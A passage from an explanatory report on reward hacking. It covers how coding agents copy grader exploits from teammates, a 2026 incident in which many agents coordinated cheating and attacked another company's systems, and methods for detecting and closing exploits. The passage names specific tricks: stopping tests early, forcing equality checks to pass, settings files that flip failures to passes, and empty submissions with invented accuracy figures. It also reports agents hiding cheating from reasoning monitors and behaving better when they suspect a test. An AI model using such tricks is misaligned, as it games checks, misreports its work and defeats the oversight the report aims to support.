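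Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in either of their models. They even added a prompt that called exploits unsafe and completely unacceptable. Rewards dipped while the model briefly followed the prompt, then recovered as it resumed exploiting, but it still behaved normally elsewhere. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples. Planted documents may explain part of the difference, by teaching a model to see reward hacking as a single trait linked to bad character. It's also possible that a model with only a few exploits to learn comes to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that learns many just picks up techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov consider both explanations unproven, and they can't rule out that they trained the models too little.

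## How exploits pass between AI agents

Developers increasingly assign several AI agents to the same project, where each can read what the others have written. An agent can then learn an exploit from a teammate's code without being trained on it, much as people who moved house learned from new neighbours which income to report. Researchers can study this more cleanly in agents than in people because they can choose the teammate and control exactly what it shares.

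### Telling an exploit from a solution

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used 163 difficult programming problems and checked the answers in two ways. Their "leaky evaluator" is an ordinary test program that loads every file an agent submits, so those files can interfere with the testing. An agent can submit code that stops the test program before it records a failure, code that returns an object that counts as equal to any answer, or a settings file that turns failures into passes. The strict evaluator calls the agent's solution directly and compares the text of its answers with the expected text, which defeats all three tricks.

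A submission counts as a confirmed exploit if it contains one of the tricks, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. The definition requires all three because code can contain a trick and still solve the problem, and a submission can fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 confirmed exploits and agreed with every label. The definition leaves out other exploits, such as storing the expected answers, so the rates may understate the amount of gaming.

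The exploits came from two small open models (ones anyone can download), called sources, which had learned them through invented documents and reinforcement learning. The source based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used the settings file, while the one based on Gemma-3-12B mainly stopped the tests early. Hu and colleagues showed the sources' passing code to fourteen target models, eight open and six closed. Each target received three, five or ten examples, with a note that they had passed the automated grader, and then wrote its own solution to a different problem.

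### Who copies

The table gives the percentage of submissions that were confirmed exploits, for seven of the fourteen targets.

| Target | Settings file, 3 examples | Settings file, 10 examples | Early stop, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
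| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Six of the eight open models and the much more capable GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent with the settings-file source. Sources that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost nothing, so seeing a teammate's code doesn't by itself explain the high rates. The settings file probably spread better than the bare command to stop the program because it looks like a reusable part of a test setup, while the command has no obvious place in a solution.

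Hu and colleagues point out that copying takes both ability and willingness. A weak model may not understand what the file does or be able to reproduce it, and a strong one may decline to use it. A low copying rate therefore doesn't show that a model is well behaved.

Another of their experiments, in which the sources wrote plans in ordinary language for the targets to carry out, helps to separate the two. Llama-3.3-70B, which never copied the settings file from code, used an exploit on 16 per cent of problems when the Qwen-based source wrote the plan, so it evidently could write one when told to. Claude Opus 4.7 used one on only 6 per cent of problems, far less often than when it copied from code. Perhaps an open instruction to cheat is easier to recognise and refuse than a file that comes with working code.

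GPT-5.5's near-zero rate also depended on having only one attempt. In another version, targets that failed could see the test report and try again. Given ten examples from the settings-file source, GPT-5.5 used an exploit in about 25 per cent of the cases where its first attempt had failed. These were the problems it found hardest, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table, but checking only first attempts would have missed the behaviour.

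### Permission and method

A teammate's successful exploit shows other agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is acceptable. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to separate these effects in 17 experiments on programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code always failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to get round it. When the record of teammates' work included one exploit marked "accepted", the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 per cent.

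With another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, a line saying that an audit had reversed the exploit's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so most agents still copied the exploit after being told it had been caught. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Approval seems to increase copying beyond the effect of seeing a method that works.

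Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted exploit. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite order among models, with an older Claude model copying exploits far more than GPT-5.5. The model versions, exploits and instructions all differed between the two studies, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

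Good examples also spread between agents. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed agents in 420 teams with a scripted teammate that admitted cheating on a broken test, stayed silent, or said it had reported the problem. Among DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, 98 per cent cheated when the teammate admitted cheating, 78 per cent when it stayed silent and 45 per cent when it said it had reported the problem. Across all seven models the differences were much smaller (66, 63 and 56 per cent), mainly because some models never cheated and others nearly always did, whatever the teammate said.

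### Chains of agents and better excuses

Exploits are harder to contain if they outlast the agent that introduced them. Hu and colleagues used chains of six coders to test whether exploits do this, with the same model throughout each chain. The first coder saw code from a source, and each later one saw only code from the coder before it. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits. The researchers then built chains from problems that were hard for each model, meaning it solved them in at most four of eight attempts without outside influence. Exploits persisted in several of these chains, and the early-stop exploit became much more common among Gemini 3.1 Pro coders.

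The exploit also changed as it spread. The Gemma-based source usually submitted only the command to stop the program. Later Gemini coders placed the command inside normal-looking code and added comments defending it. An AI judge that read only the comments found that these excuses became more frequent and more persuasive over the six steps.

With ten examples, Qwen3-235B copied the exploit in 87 per cent of submissions when it saw the sixth coder's code, compared with 16 per cent when it saw the original code from the Gemma-based source. The excuses may not explain the whole difference, because Gemini also writes better code than the source did. Ozer and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that excuses can spread. In their experiment, a cheating teammate claimed that everyone cheated. Of the agents that cheated after this message, 13.7 per cent called cheating normal in their own words, compared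 with 3.4 per cent of those that cheated beside a silent teammate. Several described it as the team's established practice, though only one teammate had said so.

### When an exploit grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues' theorem gives a condition for a rare exploit to become more common from one coder to the next. Suppose 1 per cent of the passing code is exploits and each new coder sees five examples. In about 5 per cent of attempts, the coder will then see an exploit. If the coder copies it 10 per cent of the time, 0.5 per cent of all attempts will be copied exploits.

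What matters next is how much other code passes. If 80 per cent of attempts pass without an exploit, exploits make up about 0.6 per cent of the passing code, so their share has fallen. If the problems are hard and only 20 per cent pass, the share rises to about 2.4 per cent. In general, a small share *x* becomes approximately *Rx* at the next step, where

*R* = *k* × *θ*₁ / *u*₀.

Here *k* is the number of examples, *θ*₁ is the probability of producing an exploit after seeing exactly one, and *u*₀ is the probability of passing when none of the examples is an exploit. A rare exploit grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In this model an exploit can die out without being detected, because honest successes displace it among the examples. In the copying model for people, it died out only if the scorer caught its users fast enough.

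The theorem assumes that coders never invent the exploit themselves, that each example is an independent random draw from the previous coder's passing code, and that coders all along the chain respond the same way to a given number of exploits. The last assumption may not hold, because the excuses grow along the chain. The theorem also covers only rare exploits. An exploit with *R* below 1 could still spread if many of the examples contained it, for instance because five exploits together are much more convincing than one.

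Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the copied code included an excuse. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is above 1, which implies growth. Without an excuse, the estimate was below 1.

Another experiment tested dilution directly by adding correct solutions to the pool from which coders' examples came. The formula predicted that the exploit would start to die out once added solutions made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. The exploit grew with none added, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. There were only three chains at each level, but the experiment changed the supply of correct solutions while keeping the model and the problems the same, so it is good evidence that an exploit spreads more easily when correct solutions are scarce.

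Vaid's faulty tests are an extreme case, since no honest solution could pass them. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds after one cheat was planted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Some agents probably found the cheat on their own, because in a separate experiment 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. No agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

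### Effects on the rest of the team

An exploit can also influence agents that don't copy it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each problem to one of four coders, based on the coders' past code and their records on the leaky evaluator. Several coordinators chose the exploiting coder more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model that took its place. The coordinators had been asked to get problems solved correctly, but exploits had given that coder a better record. The preference remained when the researchers removed information about the coders' size and cost. If the team shares its code, each extra assignment also exposes the other agents to more exploits.

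In another arrangement, one agent combined four coders' attempts into a final answer. When the Gemma-based source's code passed and no honest coder's did, Claude Opus 4.7, as the combining agent, delivered a confirmed exploit in 43 per cent of cases. When an honest attempt had also passed, the final answer almost never contained an exploit, whichever model did the combining.

Asking coding agents to check their own work reduced exploits for every model tested, though most models still produced some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most exploits, and several brought the number delivered to zero or nearly zero when coding agents could revise rejected work. These strict reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more exploits through after learning that the code had passed the leaky evaluator, even though the exploits worked by gaming that evaluator.

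The theorem gives a rough idea of how selective a reviewer must be. Review multiplies *R* by the acceptance rate for exploits divided by the acceptance rate for other passing code, so a reviewer that accepts both at the same rate leaves *R* unchanged. With *R* at 3.40, a reviewer that accepts 90 per cent of the other code must accept fewer than about 26 per cent of exploits to stop a rare exploit from becoming more common.

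### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

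Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, including ideas for cheating on the test. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for clues about how the test was scored. By comparison, the largest networks in Vaid's experiments had 256 agents.

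Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the messages came from those 198. This fits the finding that exploits spread best where agents rarely succeed honestly. The same pattern would appear if agents with solvable tasks finished them and had no reason to look for help.

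A single incident isn't enough to distinguish between those explanations. Hu and colleagues could measure a source's effect by replacing it with a clean version, but here nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the messages. The number taking part also grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The 1,200 that took part were a small share of tens of thousands, so the count is weak evidence of how readily a typical agent would join. The incident does show that ideas for cheating can pass among hundreds of agents within days when no researcher has planted an exploit. Vaid observed something similar on a much smaller scale, in teams of 4 and 16 agents that started with an empty record of one another's work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, and 94 per cent of those that later saw a teammate's accepted exploit cheated too.

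The counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents for much of the reading. The agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

OpenAI also reports that agents took on goals from one another, and some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. Most already had the right answer through a shortcut, but they had read that the scorer would also check their method, so they spent days looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so this work didn't raise their scores.

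## How gaming is detected and measured

A model's pass rate rises in much the same way whether it is learning to program or learning to disable the tests, so the scorer needs other evidence to tell which has happened. That evidence can come from a second measure of the same goal, odd patterns in the records, a close reading of individual attempts, or an exploit that the scorer plants to see who uses it.

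### Comparing two tests

In the 1990s many American states began to reward or punish schools according to their pupils' scores on a state test. Samples of pupils also sat a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which had no consequences for them or their schools. If a state's pupils had improved at mathematics, both sets of scores should have risen. A rise on the state test alone suggests that teachers were preparing pupils for that test. Researchers call the extra gain on the state test "score inflation".

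RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998), compared gains on Kentucky's state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, reading scores among nine- and ten-year-olds rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 77th percentile. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores hardly changed. In mathematics, the same age group gained 0.61 standard deviations on the state test between 1992 and 1996 but only 0.17 on NAEP. If the two tests were equally sensitive to learning, a little over a quarter of the state-test gain in mathematics was real.

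Stephen Klein and colleagues (2000) found something similar in RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* They had given their own tests in a small sample of Texas schools and noticed an unusual relationship with scores on the state test, so they looked at scores statewide. Gains on the Texas test were several times as large as those on NAEP. The state test also showed the score gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils shrinking, while NAEP showed it growing slightly.

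The gap between Kentucky's gains on the state test and on NAEP could have causes other than score inflation. The two tests cover somewhat different material, and if Kentucky's schools began teaching topics that only the state test covered, pupils learned something real that NAEP didn't measure. Pupils may also not try very hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. But low effort could explain the gap only if pupils tried less each time, because a constant lack of effort would lower every year's NAEP scores without changing the gain.

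A state's average also depends on who sits the test, so even a test with no stakes for schools, such as NAEP, needs checking. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and one worry was that the state had achieved this by excluding more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports on a researcher who compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test. The researcher concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

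Koretz and other colleagues had dealt with the problem of differing content in 1991. They studied a large school district where the average mathematics score for eight- and nine-year-olds fell by about half a school year when one commercial test replaced another, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who did about as badly on it as earlier pupils had done on the new test in its first year. The old test's content hadn't changed, so the most likely reason is that teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it.

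Programmers use hidden tests in the same way, and the strict evaluator that exposed exploits among coding agents was one such held-out measure. But a hidden test can't distinguish a model that cheated from one that tried and failed, because both produce code that doesn't work. This may be why *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved detection only minimally on programming problems. An AI judge was already very good at recognising clear cases.

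### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

A teacher can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers after the test. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the records of Chicago's public elementary schools for classrooms where this had probably happened. They combined two indicators because an honest classroom may well show one by chance but will rarely show both.

One indicator is a jump in scores that doesn't last. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher taught them, but they can't reproduce answers that somebody else filled in. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's gain from 0 to 1 against the gains of other classrooms, did the same for its pupils' gain in the following year, and calculated

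(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A classroom that ranks 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.86 out of a possible 2. One that ranks 0.98 and then 0.60, as might happen after a year with an excellent teacher, scores 1.12.

The other indicator is the pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of questions on many sheets, so the method looks for the least likely block of identical answers in each class. It also measures how closely pupils' answers match across the whole test. Finally, it checks whether a few questions account for most of the resemblance and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

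The overlap between the two indicators can be used to estimate how common cheating is. Suppose that, out of 10,000 classrooms, the 500 with the strangest answers and the 500 with the most suspicious jumps are marked. If nobody cheated and the indicators were unrelated, about 25 classrooms would carry both marks. If 225 do, the excess of roughly 200, or 2 per cent of all classrooms, needs another explanation. Using a more careful version of this reasoning, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened.

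The figure is a minimum because the method misses some cheating. A teacher who changes a few scattered answers on each sheet leaves no block of identical answers, and if next year's teacher cheats too, the pupils' scores won't drop. The method could also wrongly flag a teacher who has taught the whole class the same mistake.

In spring 2002, Chicago then gave the method an unusually good test by retesting more than 100 classrooms, as Jacob and Levitt describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers*. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms that the method had identified as likely cheats. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious patterns kept their gains, as did classrooms chosen at random. So the method could tell cheating from good teaching, which a search for large gains alone could not have done. The retest was a held-out measure, and Jacob and Levitt applied it after committing to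 a prediction.

### Bunching at a cut-off

When a score has a cut-off, gaming can leave too many people on the favourable side and too few on the other. The economist Justin McCrary based a formal test on this pattern in 2008. The researcher sorts scores into narrow bins, counts the people in each, and fits one smooth curve to the counts below the cut-off and another to the counts above it. Without gaming, the two curves should have about the same height at the cut-off. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of those heights.

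Suppose 1,600 families score within two points of the cut-off for a benefit, 1,000 just below and 600 just above. If the true distribution is nearly flat in that range, about 800 should be on each side, give or take 20. The log difference is ln(1,000/600) = 0.51, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Moving about 200 families from above the cut-off to below it would produce a gap of this size. A break of this kind in Colombia's poverty scores exposed the officials who had altered them.

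A break in a distribution can have innocent causes. People round their ages and incomes, and some scoring formulas produce certain totals more often than others. People can also focus honest effort on cases near a cut-off. The spike in departures from English A&E departments just before the four-hour mark came partly from patients whom doctors had treated sooner.

A density test can also miss gaming. If officials move their friends below the cut-off and an equal number of their rivals above it, the counts stay level. If they give every favoured family a score far below the cut-off, there may be no break at the cut-off. The test also estimates only how many scores were changed, not which ones, so it can't be used to take a benefit away from a particular family.

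### Reading individual attempts

AI evaluators can usually log every command a model runs and every reply it receives, whereas welfare offices have no recording of each interview. Evaluators can therefore look for the cheating itself, though they first have to decide what counts as cheating.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who work there, define cheating as solving a task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* explains that this depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any rule it was given.

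In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI had three AI models read each log alongside the intended solution and rate their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the tested model had cheated. CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5, and people then checked every success that the AI reviewers attributed to cheating.

Successful cheating was rare on most tests. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver must find a hidden string called a flag, models cheated successfully in 0.3 per cent of logs by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models must fix real software faults, the rates were 0.1 per cent for looking up the later, corrected code and 0.2 per cent for gaming the grader. The rate was 4.8 per cent on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which models must attack a server through a specific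 known weakness. In one case, GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding.

Averages like these hide large differences between models. According to CAISI, o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, a rate of 1 per cent across the 498 tasks it attempted, while the other four models had none. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag from the wording of at least one puzzle, and none succeeded.

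The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defined cheating as a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor read complete runs of the institute's own hacking tests, including each model's visible reasoning. All five models cheated in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

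AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The institute estimated how many it misses by testing it on examples people had already found, but this can't reveal types of cheating that people also missed. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning was not much more reliable, since in 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases it contained no sign of the forbidden action.

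### Why audits disagree

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles. In the basic version of the experiment, where models had web search and no instruction against cheating, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. This is over a hundred times CAISI's figure of 0.3 per cent on the same benchmark, but much of the difference arises because the two audits counted different things and used different denominators.

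| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Successes due to cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with signs of cheating | All runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Attempts to cheat | All runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with signs of cheating | All passes | 37.1% |
| AISI, its own tests | Attempts to cheat | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |

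The 15.4 per cent is the same 78 cheated passes divided by all 506 runs. It is the closest match to CAISI's figure but is still about fifty times as high. Kouremetis and colleagues used newer models and gave them dedicated search tools. They also counted a pass as cheated if the log contained any sign of cheating, while CAISI counted one only if cheating had produced the solution.

That last difference matters when measuring a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only 8 of them cleanly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4-fold. But when they told it to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20 with no sign of cheating, so it evidently could solve most of them but had taken shortcuts. The same instruction raised GPT-5.4's clean passes from 2 to 9, so its fivefold inflation also mostly reflects a choice to cheat.

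Even small differences in set-up can change the measured rate of gaming. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without, which prevented models from looking up answers online. The centre discovered the difference by reading their logs.

AI reviewers also differ in what they detect. CAISI's reviewer flagged legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles as cheating until staff gave it the intended solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues' AI judge missed cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111, so they added a program that searched for telltale commands and had people settle the remaining disagreements. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing cheating from honest failure,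 but it compared only three monitors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Agreement between reviewers is limited evidence that they are right, because they can all miss the same thing. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 87 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the model tested. On one task, all 41 cases that both judges called reward hacking depended on what the model had done during the run, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code would have had little evidence to judge by.

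Some audits use an AI model to question and provoke another model instead of reading old logs. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the scores for reward hacking in such audits depended on the auditor's briefing. Giving the auditor examples of cheating raised the scores, and giving it only a summary of a benchmark about cheating produced most of the same increase. The model under test was the same throughout, so the auditor presumably looked harder for what it had just read about.

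### Planted opportunities

An evaluator can avoid many of these judgements by building a task that a model can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench*, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025), altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. Code that follows the instructions fails, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version based on SWE-bench.

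This measures what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, which is rare in real tasks. Exploits spread most readily in these conditions, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same model cheats on problems it can solve. The model may also be treating the tests as the better guide to what the programmer wants, rather than cheating, although contradictory instructions make this harder to believe.

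The benchmark's results suggested that more capable models cheat more, with Claude models as an exception. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) contrasts these results with those of *SpecBench*, where more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend. The results may differ because stronger models are better at finding exploits but also need them less, so whether they cheat more or less would depend on how hard the tasks are.

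Another approach is to plant an exploit in a task that can also be solved honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with real-world tasks that models carry out by typing commands. A program can detect when a model uses a planted exploit, so no judge has to interpret the log. The count excludes any exploits that the model finds for itself.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models, acting as an agent, cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had a rate of 18.6 per cent, and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far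 Less Than Rivals*).

Each scenario ran five times, for a total of about 125 runs per model, so 0.8 per cent corresponds to one run. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.2 to 7.8. The order of the leading models could easily change if the test were repeated, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The test's definition is also broad. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

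A low cheating rate may mean that a model seldom cheats, or only that it seldom cheats when it suspects a test. In November 2026, peralice tried to distinguish the two in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment planted an opportunity to cheat and added one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent).

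The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. To save money, it tested only this line, which had seemed the most informative of several prompt changes in earlier work. The line announces a test and also tells the model that the evaluator is interested in behaviour. A model that tries to work out what a grader rewards could take this as the answer.

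Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's whole set of planted opportunities, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it did exploit flaws that the designers of an ordinary programming task had left by accident. Some of its solutions that looked honest also included false descriptions of the numbers in the code. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in avoiding recognisable traps. The two models tie on Gray Swan's tracker.

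*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

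### When the detector becomes a proxy

A detector is also a measurement, and people start to game it once they benefit from a clean result. Developers who want companies to buy their agents have a reason to seek a better ranking on a public tracker. They can improve their ranking by training a model not to cheat or, unintentionally, by training it to recognise planted scenarios. Penalising only the cheating that a detector finds also favours cheating that it misses. Rogero cites experiments in which developers based part of the reward on a monitor of the model's visible reasoning, and models learned to keep cheating out of that reasoning while continuing to cheat.

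Planted opportunities to game a metric are the most vulnerable to detection by the model, because they work only if it doesn't recognize them as tests. Accidental flaws are less vulnerable, since nothing about the task marks it as a trap, but evaluators can't choose where to find them. Reviewing logs works better when reviewers see every action and not just the model's account of it, because a model can omit an action from its reasoning more easily than from a log it doesn't control. That advantage shrinks as models find subtler exploits or ways to interfere with the log.

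Statistical methods for detecting gaming work well on old records, because the teachers and officials who altered scores in the 1990s didn't know what researchers would later look for and couldn't go back to hide the evidence. The same methods are less effective as permanent safeguards. A teacher who has read *Rotten Apples* can avoid identical blocks of answers, and an official who knows about density tests can spread the altered scores over ten points instead of two.

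A held-out measure is least vulnerable to gaming, as long as it carries no reward and few people know its contents in advance. This protection lasts only while nobody acts on the results. If a state began to pay schools for their NAEP scores, teachers would prepare pupils for NAEP and researchers would need another test. Similarly, a hidden test gradually becomes less reliable if a developer keeps choosing whichever model does best on it. Held-out measures also reveal little about how the gaming was done. Kentucky's NAEP scores cast doubt on the state's gains without showing what teachers had done to produce them. A scorer who wants to close an exploit has to find that out from classrooms or logs.

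## Ways of closing an exploit

A scorer who knows how an exploit works can repair the measurement, design a rule that accounts for gaming, inspect for gaming and punish it, make the scoring unpredictable, or switch to another measure. Each of these fixes can burden people who never used the exploit.

| Patch | What it changes | Likely cost to honest parties |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the measurement | The exploit no longer raises the score | Stricter checks may reject good work |
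| Design the rule for gaming | Inputs that are easy to change count for less | Real differences in those inputs count for less too |
| Audit and punish | Using the exploit becomes risky | Inspections take time, and inspectors make mistakes |
| Use secrecy or randomness | People can't tell which exploit will pay | They may not know what to improve or how to challenge an error |
| Replace the measure | The old score stops mattering | Past results are harder to compare with new ones |

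### Repairing the measurement

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 AI models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, all of which could be done honestly. In the ordinary set-up, checking scripts and leftover files sat in folders that the model could read, as they do in many public tests. Extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log took about eight steps if done honestly, but OpenAI's o3 found a leftover file containing the answers and finished in two. When asked to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented accuracy figures.

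Thaman then tried four repairs, separately and together.

| Repair | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or add codes that must carry through the work | 5.2% |
| Recheck each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Hide files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Put the grader out of reach and reject badly formed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the repairs cut the exploit rate by 87.7 per cent. If their effects had been independent, about 1.3 per cent of runs would still have contained an exploit. The combination may have done better because, when only one repair is in place, a model that finds that route closed can try another.

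The repairs seem to have hindered honest work very little. The success rate went from 83.2 per cent to 82.8 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thaman checked answers by recomputing them where the models had no access, so a correct answer copied from a leftover file still counted as a success in the ordinary set-up. The nearly unchanged rate suggests that the models could do much of this work honestly once the shortcut was gone.

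The 0.8 per cent figure is probably a little too low. A program identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But the rules describe known exploits, and a model that finds those closed has more reason to look for one the rules don't cover. Thaman expects repairs to bring diminishing returns as models improve.

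How much a test needs repairing also depends on how developers trained the model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. This fits the way reinforcement learning amplifies exploits, but their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

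Harder tasks also led to more exploits. Thaman made versions in which an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, but kept the available exploits the same. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 per cent and o3 from 11.8 to 19.6. The rise for Claude alone could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in all 13 models. A developer who finds no exploits on easy tasks may still need to repair the test for hard ones.

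### Designing the rule for gaming

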